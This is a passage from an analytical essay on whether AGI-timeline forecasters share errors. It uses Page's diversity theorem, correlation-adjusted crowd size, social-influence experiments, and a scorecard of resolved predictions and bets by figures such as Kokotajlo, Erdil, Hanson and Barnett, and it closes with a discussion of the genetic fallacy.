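The gap between two forecasts therefore depends only on personal errors. If every rationalist-linked forecaster moved their date 20 years later, the shared error S would change by 20 years and the spread would stay the same.

Forecasters can share an error that is no one's fault. If governments banned large training runs next year, nearly every forecaster's predicted date would turn out too early for the same reason. Economists call such events common shocks. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) cites a result by the economists Lahiri and Sheng that disagreement among forecasters doesn't capture all the uncertainty from common shocks.

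### Page's theorem on three dates

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an exact version of this point, the diversity prediction theorem. If the variance of the forecasts measures their spread, then:

Squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasters − variance of the forecasts

In the proof, each forecaster's error is the difference between their forecast and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging it over the group removes the cross term, because the differences from the average add up to zero. The theorem therefore holds for any group, even one whose members are all badly wrong.

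Page's lecture slides, *Leveraging Diversity*, apply the theorem to the crowd Francis Galton studied, who guessed the weight of a steer at a livestock fair. The crowd's squared error (0.6 squared pounds) equals the average squared error of the individual guesses (2,956.0) minus their variance (2,955.4). The typical guess was off by about 54 pounds and the average guess by less than one. The variance can be calculated from the guesses alone, but both errors depend on the steer's actual weight.

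The 2023 medians of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were 2027, 2036 and 2063. If we treat each median as a single guess, the average is 2042. The guesses lie 15, 6 and 21 years from that average, so the variance is (225 + 36 + 441) / 3 = 234. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the errors are 2, 7 and 34 years, and their squares average 403. The table repeats the error calculation for two other dates.

| Year the milestone arrives | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average | Error of the average forecast |
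|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 403 | 234 | 169 | 13 years too late |
| 2042 | 234 | 234 | 0 | None |
| 2070 | 1,018 | 234 | 784 | 28 years too early |

The variance is 234 in every row, so a reader who knew only the spread couldn't tell which row we are in.

Wide disagreement proves that some of the forecasters are badly wrong, which is awkward for people who cite it in their defence. A squared error can't be negative, so the forecasters' average squared error must be at least 234 wherever the truth lies, and their typical error must be at least 15 years. The spread sets no upper limit on how wrong they all are.

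With only three people, the average still contains some personal error, because three personal errors rarely cancel. The standard deviation of personal errors, estimated from these three forecasts, is about 19 years (dividing by two instead of three, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample). The average of three such errors has a standard deviation of about 11 years, even if the shared error S is zero. Personal errors alone could therefore easily put the average off by 13 years. An error of 28 years would be harder to explain that way, though three people are too few to rule it out.

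### How many forecasters a group is worth

To put a number on how much shared error weakens a group's evidence, suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², so that σ is the size of a typical error, and suppose any two errors have correlation ρ. In the earlier notation, ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from S. The variance of the average error of n forecasters is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

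m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters count as 3.6 independent ones when the correlation ρ is 0.2, and as 1.8 when it is 0.5. Each added forecaster helps less, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.2, a hundred forecasters count as 4.8, and no number of them can count as more than 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low".

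The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If the group consistently leans one way, for instance by expecting technology too early, it does worse than m suggests. Page's slides include a fuller formula with the square of that lean as a separate term, and adding forecasters who lean the same way does not reduce it.

Nobody can measure ρ for the arrival of AGI, which will happen once, and estimates from other fields vary widely. Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that the errors of human forecasters in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make ten of them equivalent to between 5.3 and 2.7 independent forecasters. Spiro also gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, even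 though competing companies had built them. Part of that correlation was unavoidable, because on a question that turns out "yes", everyone who said 50% is wrong by the same amount, whether or not they share a bias.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of why experts' judgements resemble each other. They cited earlier studies that had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Where these figures compare estimates instead of errors, some of the correlation comes from experts being right together. But the figures are high enough that 0.5 would be a plausible guess for the correlation between errors in a small network whose members read each other's drafts.

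The same mathematics shows whom to add to a panel. Broomell and Budescu restate a 1978 formula by Hogarth in which a group's accuracy, meaning the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, depends as much on how similar its members are as on how good each one is. If a forecaster has an accuracy of 0.6, adding an equally accurate one whose forecasts correlate with theirs at 0.9 gives the pair an accuracy of about 0.62. Adding a worse forecaster instead, with an accuracy of 0.4 but a correlation of only 0.1, gives about 0.67. So someone who finds Hanson's arguments weaker than Kokotajlo's may still do better to average their forecasts than to average Kokotajlo's with those of another member of the AI Futures Project.

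### What the spread does limit

The reply from disagreement is right that spread carries some information about shared error. Only personal errors contribute to the spread, so its expected size in a large group is

Expected variance of the forecasts = σ²(1 − ρ)

If we know σ, the typical size of forecasters' errors on a question, a wide spread limits how large ρ can be. Suppose a large group's forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 years. The table shows the largest possible ρ for three values of σ.

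| Typical error (σ) | Implied ρ | Standard deviation of the shared part | Most independent forecasters the group can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | 0.22 | 8 years | 4.5 |
| 20 years | 0.44 | 13 years | 2.3 |
| 30 years | 0.75 | 26 years | 1.3 |

A 15-year spread among AGI forecasts is a good defense against the charge that forecasters think alike if they are usually wrong by about 17 years, because little room is left for shared error. But if they are usually wrong by 30 years, the same spread is consistent with nearly all of them being wrong in the same direction. The argument from disagreement therefore depends on how large forecasters' errors usually are, and people who make it rarely give a figure.

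One way to estimate the forecasters' typical error is from their own stated uncertainty. If a forecaster is well calibrated (their 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time), their typical error should match the width of those ranges. Disagreement made up about 16% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of 2030 growth, and their own uncertainty made up the other 84%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.2, which is an estimate of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. So if these economists are well calibrated, ρ is about 0.8. Their errors would then come mostly from shared causes, such as a recession that none of them foresees.

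For LEAP's experts, the same calculation implies a ρ of about zero, because disagreement made up 51% of the variation in their forecasts. AI experts could hardly share no errors, since a single war or law could delay the events they all forecast. It is more likely that they are overconfident. An expert who sees equally informed colleagues disagree this much, and who accepts that all of them might be missing something, should give a range wider than the spread of their forecasts.

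We also can't assume that σ stays fixed as the spread grows, because hard questions tend to increase both. Ramdowar's study of a company's AI stock advisers is a small but clear example. The advisers represented seven investment frameworks but all ran on versions of Google's Gemini. Ramdowar sorted 928 forecasts of three-month returns by how much the advisers disagreed. In the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement, the advisers' average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points, and in the quarter with the most, by 21.1. Predicting no price change missed by 9.9 and 21.2 points, respectively, so the disagreement mostly marked the shares that were hard to predict. It was also no sign of independence, since the advisers shared one underlying model.

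A wide spread has a more practical benefit for planners. The range from 2027 to 2063 covers 36 years of possible arrival dates, while a group that agreed on 2027 to 2029 would leave planners unprepared for nearly all of them. When the true date falls inside the range, at least one forecaster is too early and another too late, so averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error. A defender of the forecasters can fairly claim this benefit for the 2023 dates, but less so for the narrower range that Kokotajlo and Erdil gave in 2026.

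### One premise, many dates

Forecasters who rely on the same flawed dataset can still end up decades apart, and a simplified compute forecast shows what the flaw does to their dates. Suppose three forecasters measure the distance to AGI in steps of effective compute, and all take the pace of one step a year from the same dataset. They disagree about how many steps remain and say 4, 13 and 40. Counting from 2023, they forecast 2027, 2036 and 2063. (The participants in the 2023 dialogue reasoned differently, but the numbers match.)

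If the dataset overstates progress and the true pace is half a step a year, every forecaster's wait should have been twice as long, which moves their dates to 2031, 2049 and 2103. The longest wait is still ten times the shortest after the correction. Comparing the three forecasts would not have revealed the mistake, because it shortened every wait by the same proportion.

A forecaster can still be too late despite this mistake. If 13 steps really remained, AGI arrives in 2049, and the forecaster who said 2063 is 14 years too late. That person overestimated the number of steps by more than the group overestimated the pace. The shared premise about pace made every date earlier than it would otherwise have been, including 2063, but checking only whether the forecasters fell on the same side of the truth would miss it.

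In this example the shared error multiplies the waiting time instead of adding a fixed number of years. If we take logarithms of the waits, the shared error is again an S that is the same for everyone, and Page's theorem works as before. The choice of scale also affects the average. The ordinary average of 4, 13 and 40 years is 19, which gives 2042. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 13 years, or 2036. Including Hanson's 2150 moves the ordinary average to 2069 but the geometric mean only to about 2046.

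Broomell and Budescu's model covers the more common case, in which people look at the same evidence but weigh it differently. In the model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of several cues plus some personal noise. Suppose there are two cues, such as the trend in benchmarks and the trend in revenue. One expert gives them weights of two-thirds and one-third, and the other does the reverse. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no noise, the two experts' estimates correlate at 0.93. Even if the cues are uncorrelated, the estimates correlate at 0.8. Opposite priorities therefore produce less independence than one would expect. The correlation between the cues is central to the model, and the correlation between the estimates falls to that level only if each expert ignores the cue the other uses.

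Erdil and Kokotajlo can sincerely disagree about which evidence matters and still depend on the same few measurements. The best protection against shared error would be evidence that doesn't come from those measurements, and a new forecaster adds such evidence only by using other sources.

### When forecasters see each other's numbers

Estimation experiments give some idea of what happens when members of a group read and defer to each other's forecasts, as the rationalist-linked forecasters sometimes do. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing,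 depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no reason to conform.

Seeing other people's estimates brought the students' own estimates much closer together but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more person on each side of the middle to capture it than in groups without this information. The students became more confident, although the group had not become more accurate. An official consulting such a group would have seen a narrow range and confident advisers, but would have had less reason to trust either.

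People who cite this study against the forecasters tend to leave out that the typical individual in it must have become more accurate. By Page's theorem, the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance, and in the experiment the variance fell a lot while the group's error hardly changed. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* later reported such an improvement directly. People guessed a proportion, saw the guesses of others and tried again, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100. So reading Kokotajlo may well make Lifland a better forecaster, while making the two of them together less informative than two independent forecasters.

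Later work disagreed about whether social influence harms a group's average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the one in Zurich. They found that the effect depends on how the first, private estimates are distributed. When a few people guess far too high, they pull the plain average away from the truth. A group then often does better if one person has more influence than the rest, since that person is unlikely to be one of the high guessers. When the first estimates are roughly symmetrical, equal influence works better.

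Dates for AGI have the lopsided shape, with most forecasts fairly near and a few very far away. That might favour letting influential people shape the group's view if chance decided who became influential, as it does in the model. But in the rationalist community, people like Yudkowsky became influential partly because of their opinions about AI, which could easily pull the group toward those opinions.

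A group can also converge on a wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how estimates in a biased crowd bunch more tightly around the biased value once people see what others think, which looks like agreement. Its remedy is to account for individual differences, especially in how much each person resists being swayed. For AI forecasts, that would mean paying extra attention to people who saw the METR report and didn't change their forecasts much, though some of them may just be stubborn.

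The best evidence from real forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament whose data include 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that forecasters who received the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than those with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams, and for groups of three the figure was 1.21. People may not have joined teams at random, so teammates' shared errors could reflect similar people ending up together.

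An increase of 15% is modest, and it should worry the critics as much as the forecasters. If rationalist-linked forecasters share errors to the same degree as these teammates, they lose fairly little independence by talking to each other. The tournament's finding about training is less reassuring, because taking the same course links forecasters much less closely than building their forecasts on the same equation. Most of the error forecasters share may come from the questions. Three forecasters in the tournament were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of equal skill would have been, and difficult questions can produce that result even when forecasters have no contact with each other.

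The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil shrank from 36 years to 13. Even ignoring the change in milestone, the formula for expected spread allows two very different explanations. If ρ stayed the same, their typical error fell by nearly two-thirds. If their typical error stayed the same and ρ started at 0.2, it is now about 0.9, meaning their errors became much more alike without getting smaller. Two people are far too few to estimate either number, and the explanation is probably a mixture of the two.

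Forecasters can also converge because they have little new information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters whose forecasts drift towards the same long-run average as their information ages. Their disagreement falls while their uncertainty rises. This explanation doesn't fit November 2026, when the AI forecasters changed their forecasts in response to new evidence from METR.

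Spiro tried to separate learning from imitation in a different setting, by testing whether people on Metaculus had begun to copy chatbots. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the community's forecasts moved towards the answers chatbots would have given, but they also moved towards the correct answers. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no clear sign of copying. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect, and it required questions that had already resolved.

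## Whether the rival camps erred in the same direction

Predictions that have come due can show the direction of the error the camps share, but the spread of their forecasts can't show how large it is. By late 2026 the camps had a record of resolved predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue and AI's effect on research, along with a handful of bets. Most looked only one to four years ahead, and none settles when AGI will arrive.

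### The survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had heard about the survey from the website AI Digest. Two of the rival groups, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, worked with AI Digest on scoring the results.

The respondents resembled the community that critics have in mind. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Of the 73% who reported experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Cotra was one of the respondents and came third.

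| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
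| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one sizable overestimate and two sizable underestimates. Respondents did worse on real-world events. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They also expected far more public concern than there was.

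The revenue miss shows how a shared error can arise. Everyone who answered that question saw the same starting figure, $4.7 billion, which used an outdated OpenAI number from the previous August. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which gives about $22 billion from the correct figure. So the outdated number could account for nearly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually multiplied by about 4.8. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the answer.

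People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The overall median on FrontierMath was almost exact, so the first group's forecasts there were probably too high and the second group's too low. The two groups were about equally accurate. On the research benchmarks, the short-timeline group's average score was −0.014 and the other group's was +0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

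This is weak evidence about forecasters like Erdil, because only a tenth of the respondents expected such machines after 2040. Most of the "long" group expected them in the 2030s.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They measured how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario's schedule and found that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take about three years to arrive.

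The 65% is an average of very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the team had expected a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's time horizons were moving at 1.04x the pace of a central run of the team's model, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
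- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule.
- AI's speed-up of software research was well behind.

Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they thought was a poor guide to how capable AI was becoming.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that even the 65% average overstated the scenario's accuracy, because it mainly reflected benchmarks and data centre construction. The scenario depends on the speed-up of research, which by the team's own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. The criticism was fair in February. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is true but doesn't address the point about research.

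By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, which may explain some of the change. Their biggest miss was again public attention to AI. One commenter noted that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and that leaving this item out would have shortened the group's timelines.

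Progress slower than *AI 2027* depicts also does not necessarily mean that a forecast was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, described it as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario". By that description, about four out of five possible futures would be slower, so slower progress was to be expected.

### An acceleration the model had nearly ruled out

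The group's worst miss was in the other direction. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave a probability of under 4% to the 1.7x speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report in November.

The two results differ partly because they compare different things. The grading compared a basket of public measures, mostly for 2025, with a deliberately fast scenario. The 4% came from the group's own probability distribution for one quantity, AI's contribution to the pace of research, late in 2026. Progress can easily be slower than a fast scenario in one year and faster than a central forecast in the next.

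But the two results also overlap. In February, AI's speed-up of research was among the items furthest behind the scenario, yet by November a closely related measure was five months ahead of it. Either AI's contribution jumped during 2026, or one of the estimates is badly off. Both estimates are partly judgement. The February figure was the forecasters' guess from outside the companies, and they had also lowered their estimate for early 2025, which made the scenario's starting point look too high.

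The November figure came from inside one company, and Cotra points out that the measure METR could publish was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That version showed progress about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. So even the result that counted against the AI Futures Project's model relies on a method from Epoch.

How surprising the result is depends on where in METR's range the truth lies. The 1.7x figure is 2^0.8, based on METR's central estimate of a doubling. The low end of the range gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2x, which would be a much smaller surprise, and the high end gives 3^0.8, or about 2.4x. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure, including wrong settings and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion.

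### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and belongs to the network under discussion, compared several groups' predictions over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated its speed, and things they said were six months away usually took six to 18 months.

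Todd counted himself among those whose forecasts were too slow. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

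The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

Todd's account is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so scoring them requires some generous interpretation. But the pattern agrees with the formal scoring of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On three AI benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average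 probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI won in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

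### What the sceptics predicted

Hanson's clearest checkable prediction was a bet that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. On Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, 360 forecasters put his chance at 0.1%. OpenAI took in about $4 billion in 2024 alone, so he was wrong by a factor of at least four. He had said this kind of evidence would change his mind.

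Barnett and Besiroglu were on the long-timelines side in 2022, when they offered even odds against people who expected AGI soon. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the pair would win if no more than one event on a list happened before 2026. The list included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Barnett conceded within a year, about three years early, because he thought he would probably lose and that a win would rest on a technicality. Both men paid. He also thought several of the milestones had been badly chosen, so the loss partly reflects poor questions. He has since been closer to the short-timelines side.

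Barnett's later bets are against people outside the forecasting camps. After ChatGPT scored a D, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Barnett in *AI Bet!* that AI would still do badly on Caplan's university exams by January 2029. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan wrote that Barnett seemed likely to win.

Erdil has bet less, but he made predictions with dates. In the 2023 dialogue, his median scenario had AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and it took less than two. Even after he moved it up in 2025, his revenue forecast of $30 billion to $100 billion around 2028 or 2029 was too slow. By Todd's figures, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026.

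### Which side of the truth

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | GPT models earn under $1 billion before 2025 | About $4 billion in 2024 | Too slow |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one listed milestone before 2026 | Both conceded | Too slow |
| Erdil, 2023 | Olympiad gold in about five years | Less than two years | Too slow |
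| Erdil, 2025 | Leading companies earn $30–100 billion around 2028 or 2029 | Anthropic at about $65 billion in September 2026 | Too slow |
| Kokotajlo's team, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Kokotajlo's team, April 2025 | Largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up from AI | 1.7x, on METR's estimate | Too slow |

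In 2025 the camps erred partly in opposite directions. The *AI 2027* team expected benchmarks and research automation to advance faster than they did, while Erdil expected mathematics and revenue to progress more slowly than they did. Kokotajlo also has an older record of leaning early. In 2023 he gave a 45% probability to AGI arriving between 2024 and 2026, and his latest forecast still places it in the future. That doesn't make the 2023 forecast a failure, since he thought arrival in that period slightly less likely than not, but it contrasts with the sceptics' errors, which all came from expecting too little progress. Averaging Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts in those years would have given better results than following either one.

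That changed in 2026, when nearly every group's revenue forecast was too low, including the most aggressive one. The speed-up at Anthropic surprised both the AI Futures Project and the sceptics. Todd may be the exception on revenue, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. So both camps underestimated AI in this period, the fast camp by less than the slow one.

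That is an odd result for the homogeneity critique. The critics are right that people in different camps can miss together, but they have usually worried that the community talks itself into expecting too much too soon, and here the forecasters expected too little. Superforecasters and the public, most of whom have no connection to the community, missed by more in the same direction. Membership therefore can't be the main cause of the error, although people inside the network may still have had their own version of it.

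Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he and others split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The older compute models, which most of these forecasters share, also erred towards lateness, as far as anyone can tell before AGI arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* notes that Cotra's 2020 model put the median date of AGI at 2053, and that Davidson's revision moved it only ten years earlier, which already "feels on the late side".

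The 2026 misses deserve less weight than their number suggests, because revenue, benchmark scores and faster research at Anthropic all rose in the same surge, which makes them closer to one observation than to several. Some forecasts also missed in the other direction. Cotra expected AI to book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it as a personal assistant before it could handle hour-long coding tasks. By early 2025 it could handle the coding tasks, but the assistant hadn't arrived. Forecasters in the 2025 survey and the *AI 2027* team both overestimated how much the public would care.

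### From benchmarks to takeoff

A resolved prediction helps to decide between two camps only if they expected different things. In terms of odds:

Odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result on the fast view ÷ probability of the result on the slow view)

If a benchmark score is 1.2 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, someone who began at even odds would end up about 55% confident in the fast view. Most benchmark results are probably about this weak as evidence, because the camps disagree less about the scores than about what the scores mean. The survey's review gives Lifland and Erdil as its example. Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect it to take decades before AI does most work, because he thinks benchmarks leave out the hard parts of a job.

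Revenue helps more in telling the camps' timeline forecasts apart, and Erdil moved his dates partly because of it. It does little to test their takeoff forecasts, because companies could earn enormous sums from ordinary office work whether or not a software feedback loop takes hold. Of the results so far, only METR's estimate bears directly on that loop, and it measures a doubling, while the forecasters disagree about what happens at tenfold or hundredfold.

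The tournament offers a direct test of whether forecasters who are accurate on short-run questions should be trusted more on long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The long-run questions were about risk rather than takeoff, and only 38 short-run questions had resolved, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. But nobody has yet shown that forecasters who do well on benchmark questions deserve more credence about an intelligence explosion.

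Bets on growth would be a better test, but they take longer to settle. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. That side breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%, so taking the bet doesn't imply that MacAskill thinks explosive growth is likely. Barnett has an open bet with Ted Sanders that world output or energy use will rise by 30% in a year before 2043. In 2025 Barnett estimated that 30% growth was 20 years away or slightly more, so he could lose the bet without his forecast being far wrong.

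Bets also work badly for people who expect the fastest takeoff. Kokotajlo declined a €10,000 bet on superintelligence by the end of 2028 because he expects money to be worth much less to him after AGI. He has made several smaller bets, about $1,000 in total, to show that he is serious.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have agreed on one test that avoids the problem, because they staked their opinions instead of money. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code, and he has a list of machine-learning experiments that he would need engineers to run. In late 2023 he thought AI could probably replace those engineers within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than fifteen. If it happens by late 2027, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view. Otherwise Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's. AI already does much of the coding at the leading companies, so Kokotajlo looks likely to win,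 though this too tests only coding and not what follows it.

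## When judging a forecast by its authors' community is a fallacy

Resolved predictions have given little evidence about takeoff so far, so readers often judge takeoff forecasts by the people who make them. Defenders of the forecasters call this the genetic fallacy. Whether they are right depends on what the critic concludes from a forecast's origin. Critics draw at least four conclusions, often without separating them:

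- The forecast is false because rationalists made it.
- People who can't check the forecast should trust it less.
- Agreement within the group counts for less than agreement among strangers.
- The group has overlooked a particular premise.

Calling a forecast false because its authors belong to a particular community is a fallacy. Other conclusions drawn from that membership can be sound, but they need evidence that critics often don't supply.

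### What logicians mean by the term

The chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the mistake as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin". In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement traces the term to the 1920s or 1930s. He writes that early users, including Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel in their 1934 logic textbook, meant a narrower mistake, confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history. For example, the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists believe in the ring because of experiments. Since Hans Reichenbach in 1938, philosophers have called how an idea arises the context of discovery and what supports it the context of justification, as Ward recounts in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010).

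Logic textbooks now apply the term "genetic fallacy" to beliefs of any kind, but they disagree about whether it covers praise as well as blame. Klement points to a 1986 textbook that defines the fallacy as condemning a claim because of its source, and explains that an idea's origin is irrelevant. If origins were irrelevant, praising a claim because of its source would be just as fallacious.

Defenders of the forecasters also treat a forecast's origin as evidence. Williams gives two grounds for taking the superintelligence perspective seriously. One is that many smart and well-informed people do, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. The other, which he considers more important, is the arguments and trends themselves. Anyone who says a forecast's origin has no bearing on its truth has to give up the first ground.

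Klement thinks the textbook rule is too simple. If someone with good eyesight looks at a cat from a few feet away in daylight and comes to believe it is on the mat, how the belief arose is an excellent reason to think it true. A belief's origin is relevant when we can use it to judge how reliably the belief follows the facts.

### "False because rationalists made it"

An unreliable origin doesn't make a belief false. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. To infer from a belief's source that the belief is false, a critic would have to show that the source is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such sources are rare.

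A little arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose forecasters who think for themselves say "yes, AGI by 2030" 75% of the time if that is true and 25% of the time if it is false. Their yes is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 3, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Now suppose there is a chance c that a forecaster just repeats the community's view, which is yes, whatever the facts. The ratio becomes

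Likelihood ratio = [c + 0.75(1 − c)] / [c + 0.25(1 − c)]

Here c is the chance that a forecaster says yes out of conformity, and the ratio is how many times more likely a yes is when the truth is yes than when it is no. When c is zero, the ratio is 3, and a yes moves a reader from 10% to 25%. When c is one half, the ratio is 1.4 and the reader moves to about 13%. When c is 1, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 10%. Conformity can reduce a forecaster's opinion to no evidence at all, but it can't push the reader below 10%. That would take forecasters who say yes more often when the truth is no than when it is yes.

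Most of the forecasters' misses in 2026 were underestimates, the opposite of what people who accuse them of hype would predict.

Klement allows one exception that does apply here. An astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about someone's life is probably wrong more often than right, because nearly all detailed predictions are false. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story, so a critic can be confident that events won't follow it exactly. But the same would be true of a month-by-month scenario from the Federal Reserve, and this objection doesn't count against a forecaster who spreads probability over several decades.

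### Trust from people who cannot check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between rival experts. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives an example in which you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You are right to stop believing the descriptions, although you have learned nothing about the cars that had already passed. The speaker's word was your only evidence, so only facts about the speaker could strengthen or weaken it.

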